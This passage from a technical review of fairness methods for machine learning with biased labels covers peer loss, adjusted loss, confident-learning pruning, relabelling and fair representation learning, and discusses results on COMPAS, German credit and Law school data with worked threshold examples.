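| COMPAS, violent crime, four groups | 0.4%, 60.2% | 7.2%, 52.2% | 7.8%, 55.4% | 0.7%, 52.7% |
| German credit | 0.7%, 74.5% | 2.7%, 70.5% | 11.1%, 71.5% | 1.6%, 70.5% |
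| Law school | 0.6%, 90.7% | 2.7%, 90.2% | 2.0%, 89.9% | 0.6%, 90.3% |

Peer loss narrowed the gap in all five datasets, while the adjusted loss failed to do so in two. Neither recovered much of the lost accuracy, except on the first COMPAS task. A model can also have a small gap without distinguishing good risks from bad ones. About 70% of the German applicants are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have no gap and an accuracy of 70%.

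The theory behind these tests has a weakness too. Wang and colleagues correct the constraint as well as the loss, using a formula that infers a group's real true positive rate from its recorded rates. The formula assumes that the model's decision is independent of a person's true label, given the recorded label, which is false for any useful model. In the example of two identical groups, the formula puts B's true positive rate at 50% when the real rate is 80%. The results are therefore better evidence of how the methods performed on these datasets than of how they would perform elsewhere.

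Correcting labels that were already right does harm. When Wang and colleagues applied the adjusted loss to Adult without flipping any labels, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap grew from 0.5% to 3.5%. On the COMPAS arrest data, the gap shrank from 4.5% to 2.9%. They suggest that the arrest labels may contain more human bias than Adult's, but one comparison on each dataset can't establish that.

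### Pruning and relabelling

Li and colleagues' group-specific version of confident learning removes suspected label errors from the training data. It requires the group attribute and assumes that errors are random within each group and class. In their simulation, ordinary confident learning left the disadvantaged group with a higher share of mislabelled positives than random removal would have.

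The hate speech test used social media posts about young adults and about older people. The flawed labels came from a single survey question, and the reference labels came from a more careful measure covering eight aspects of hate speech. The group-specific method found more of the wrong labels, with about the same share of false alarms.

In both tests, Li and colleagues judged the cleaned labels but didn't train a new model on them. That step matters because deleting a mislabelled person's record doesn't put a correct one in its place. Suppose pruning removes exactly the 30% of B's positives that have the wrong label. B's positives are then underrepresented, and the odds of a positive label are 0.7 times the true odds. The effective threshold for B falls from 0.71 to 0.59, still above 0.50. Relabelling those people as positive, or giving the remaining positives more weight, would bring it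 down to 0.50.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared six relabelling methods. They flipped labels in standard datasets to favour one group, applied each method, and trained models on the results. In some datasets, they used an arbitrary feature as the sensitive attribute. A hybrid method achieved the best balance of accuracy and fairness. It sorts people into clusters, treats labels that disagree with their cluster as doubtful, and relabels a doubtful case when two very different models agree. A method that gives people the most common label in their cluster reduced discrimination the most but lost more accuracy. Both methods rely on most labels among similar people being right, so they fail when most of a group's labels are wrong, as did the method that corrected labels on bird photographs by comparing them with similar images.

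### Correcting the features

The most direct remedy for feature bias is better measurement. In the earlier lending example, groups A and B were equally creditworthy but B's records were noisier, and the lender's true positive rate was 64% in A and 33% in B. The lender could close this gap by lowering the standard for B, as an equal opportunity constraint might require. It would then approve 21% of B instead of 8%, and B's false positive rate would rise from 3% to about 13%. If B's records were instead as precise as A's, B's true positive rate would also rise to 64%, but its false positive rate would stay below 4%. The constraint reduces false negatives in B by accepting more false positives, but it gives the lender no new information about who will repay.

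Adding features can help for the same reason. But as the earlier postcode examples showed, a feature that also reveals the group may help B when the labels are correct and hurt B when they are biased. The labels therefore need checking before anyone adds such a feature.

### The limits of fair representation learning

Fair representation learning instead removes information that identifies the group. Jones and colleagues prove that this can't be both effective and harmless when training and test data have the same distribution, but their proof applies to ideal networks with unlimited data. A real network trained on a few hundred images might pick up group information that is useless for the task, and the proof doesn't rule out a benefit from removing it. However, Jones and colleagues also cite four earlier comparisons in which the method never consistently outperformed ordinary training when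 the test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

If the labels are correct and the groups really differ, the method reduces accuracy, and not only by removing features that just reflect group membership. In the three-strengths example, with base rates of 40% and 20%, 26% of A and 18% of B have strong evidence, so the strength of a person's evidence is correlated with their group. A representation that revealed nothing about the group would also have to lose some of the information in that evidence.

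The method is more likely to work when only the training labels contain errors, although it did little about them in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Even if it improved the real decisions, a developer who has only the recorded labels couldn't observe the benefit, because the model would seem worse when measured against those labels.
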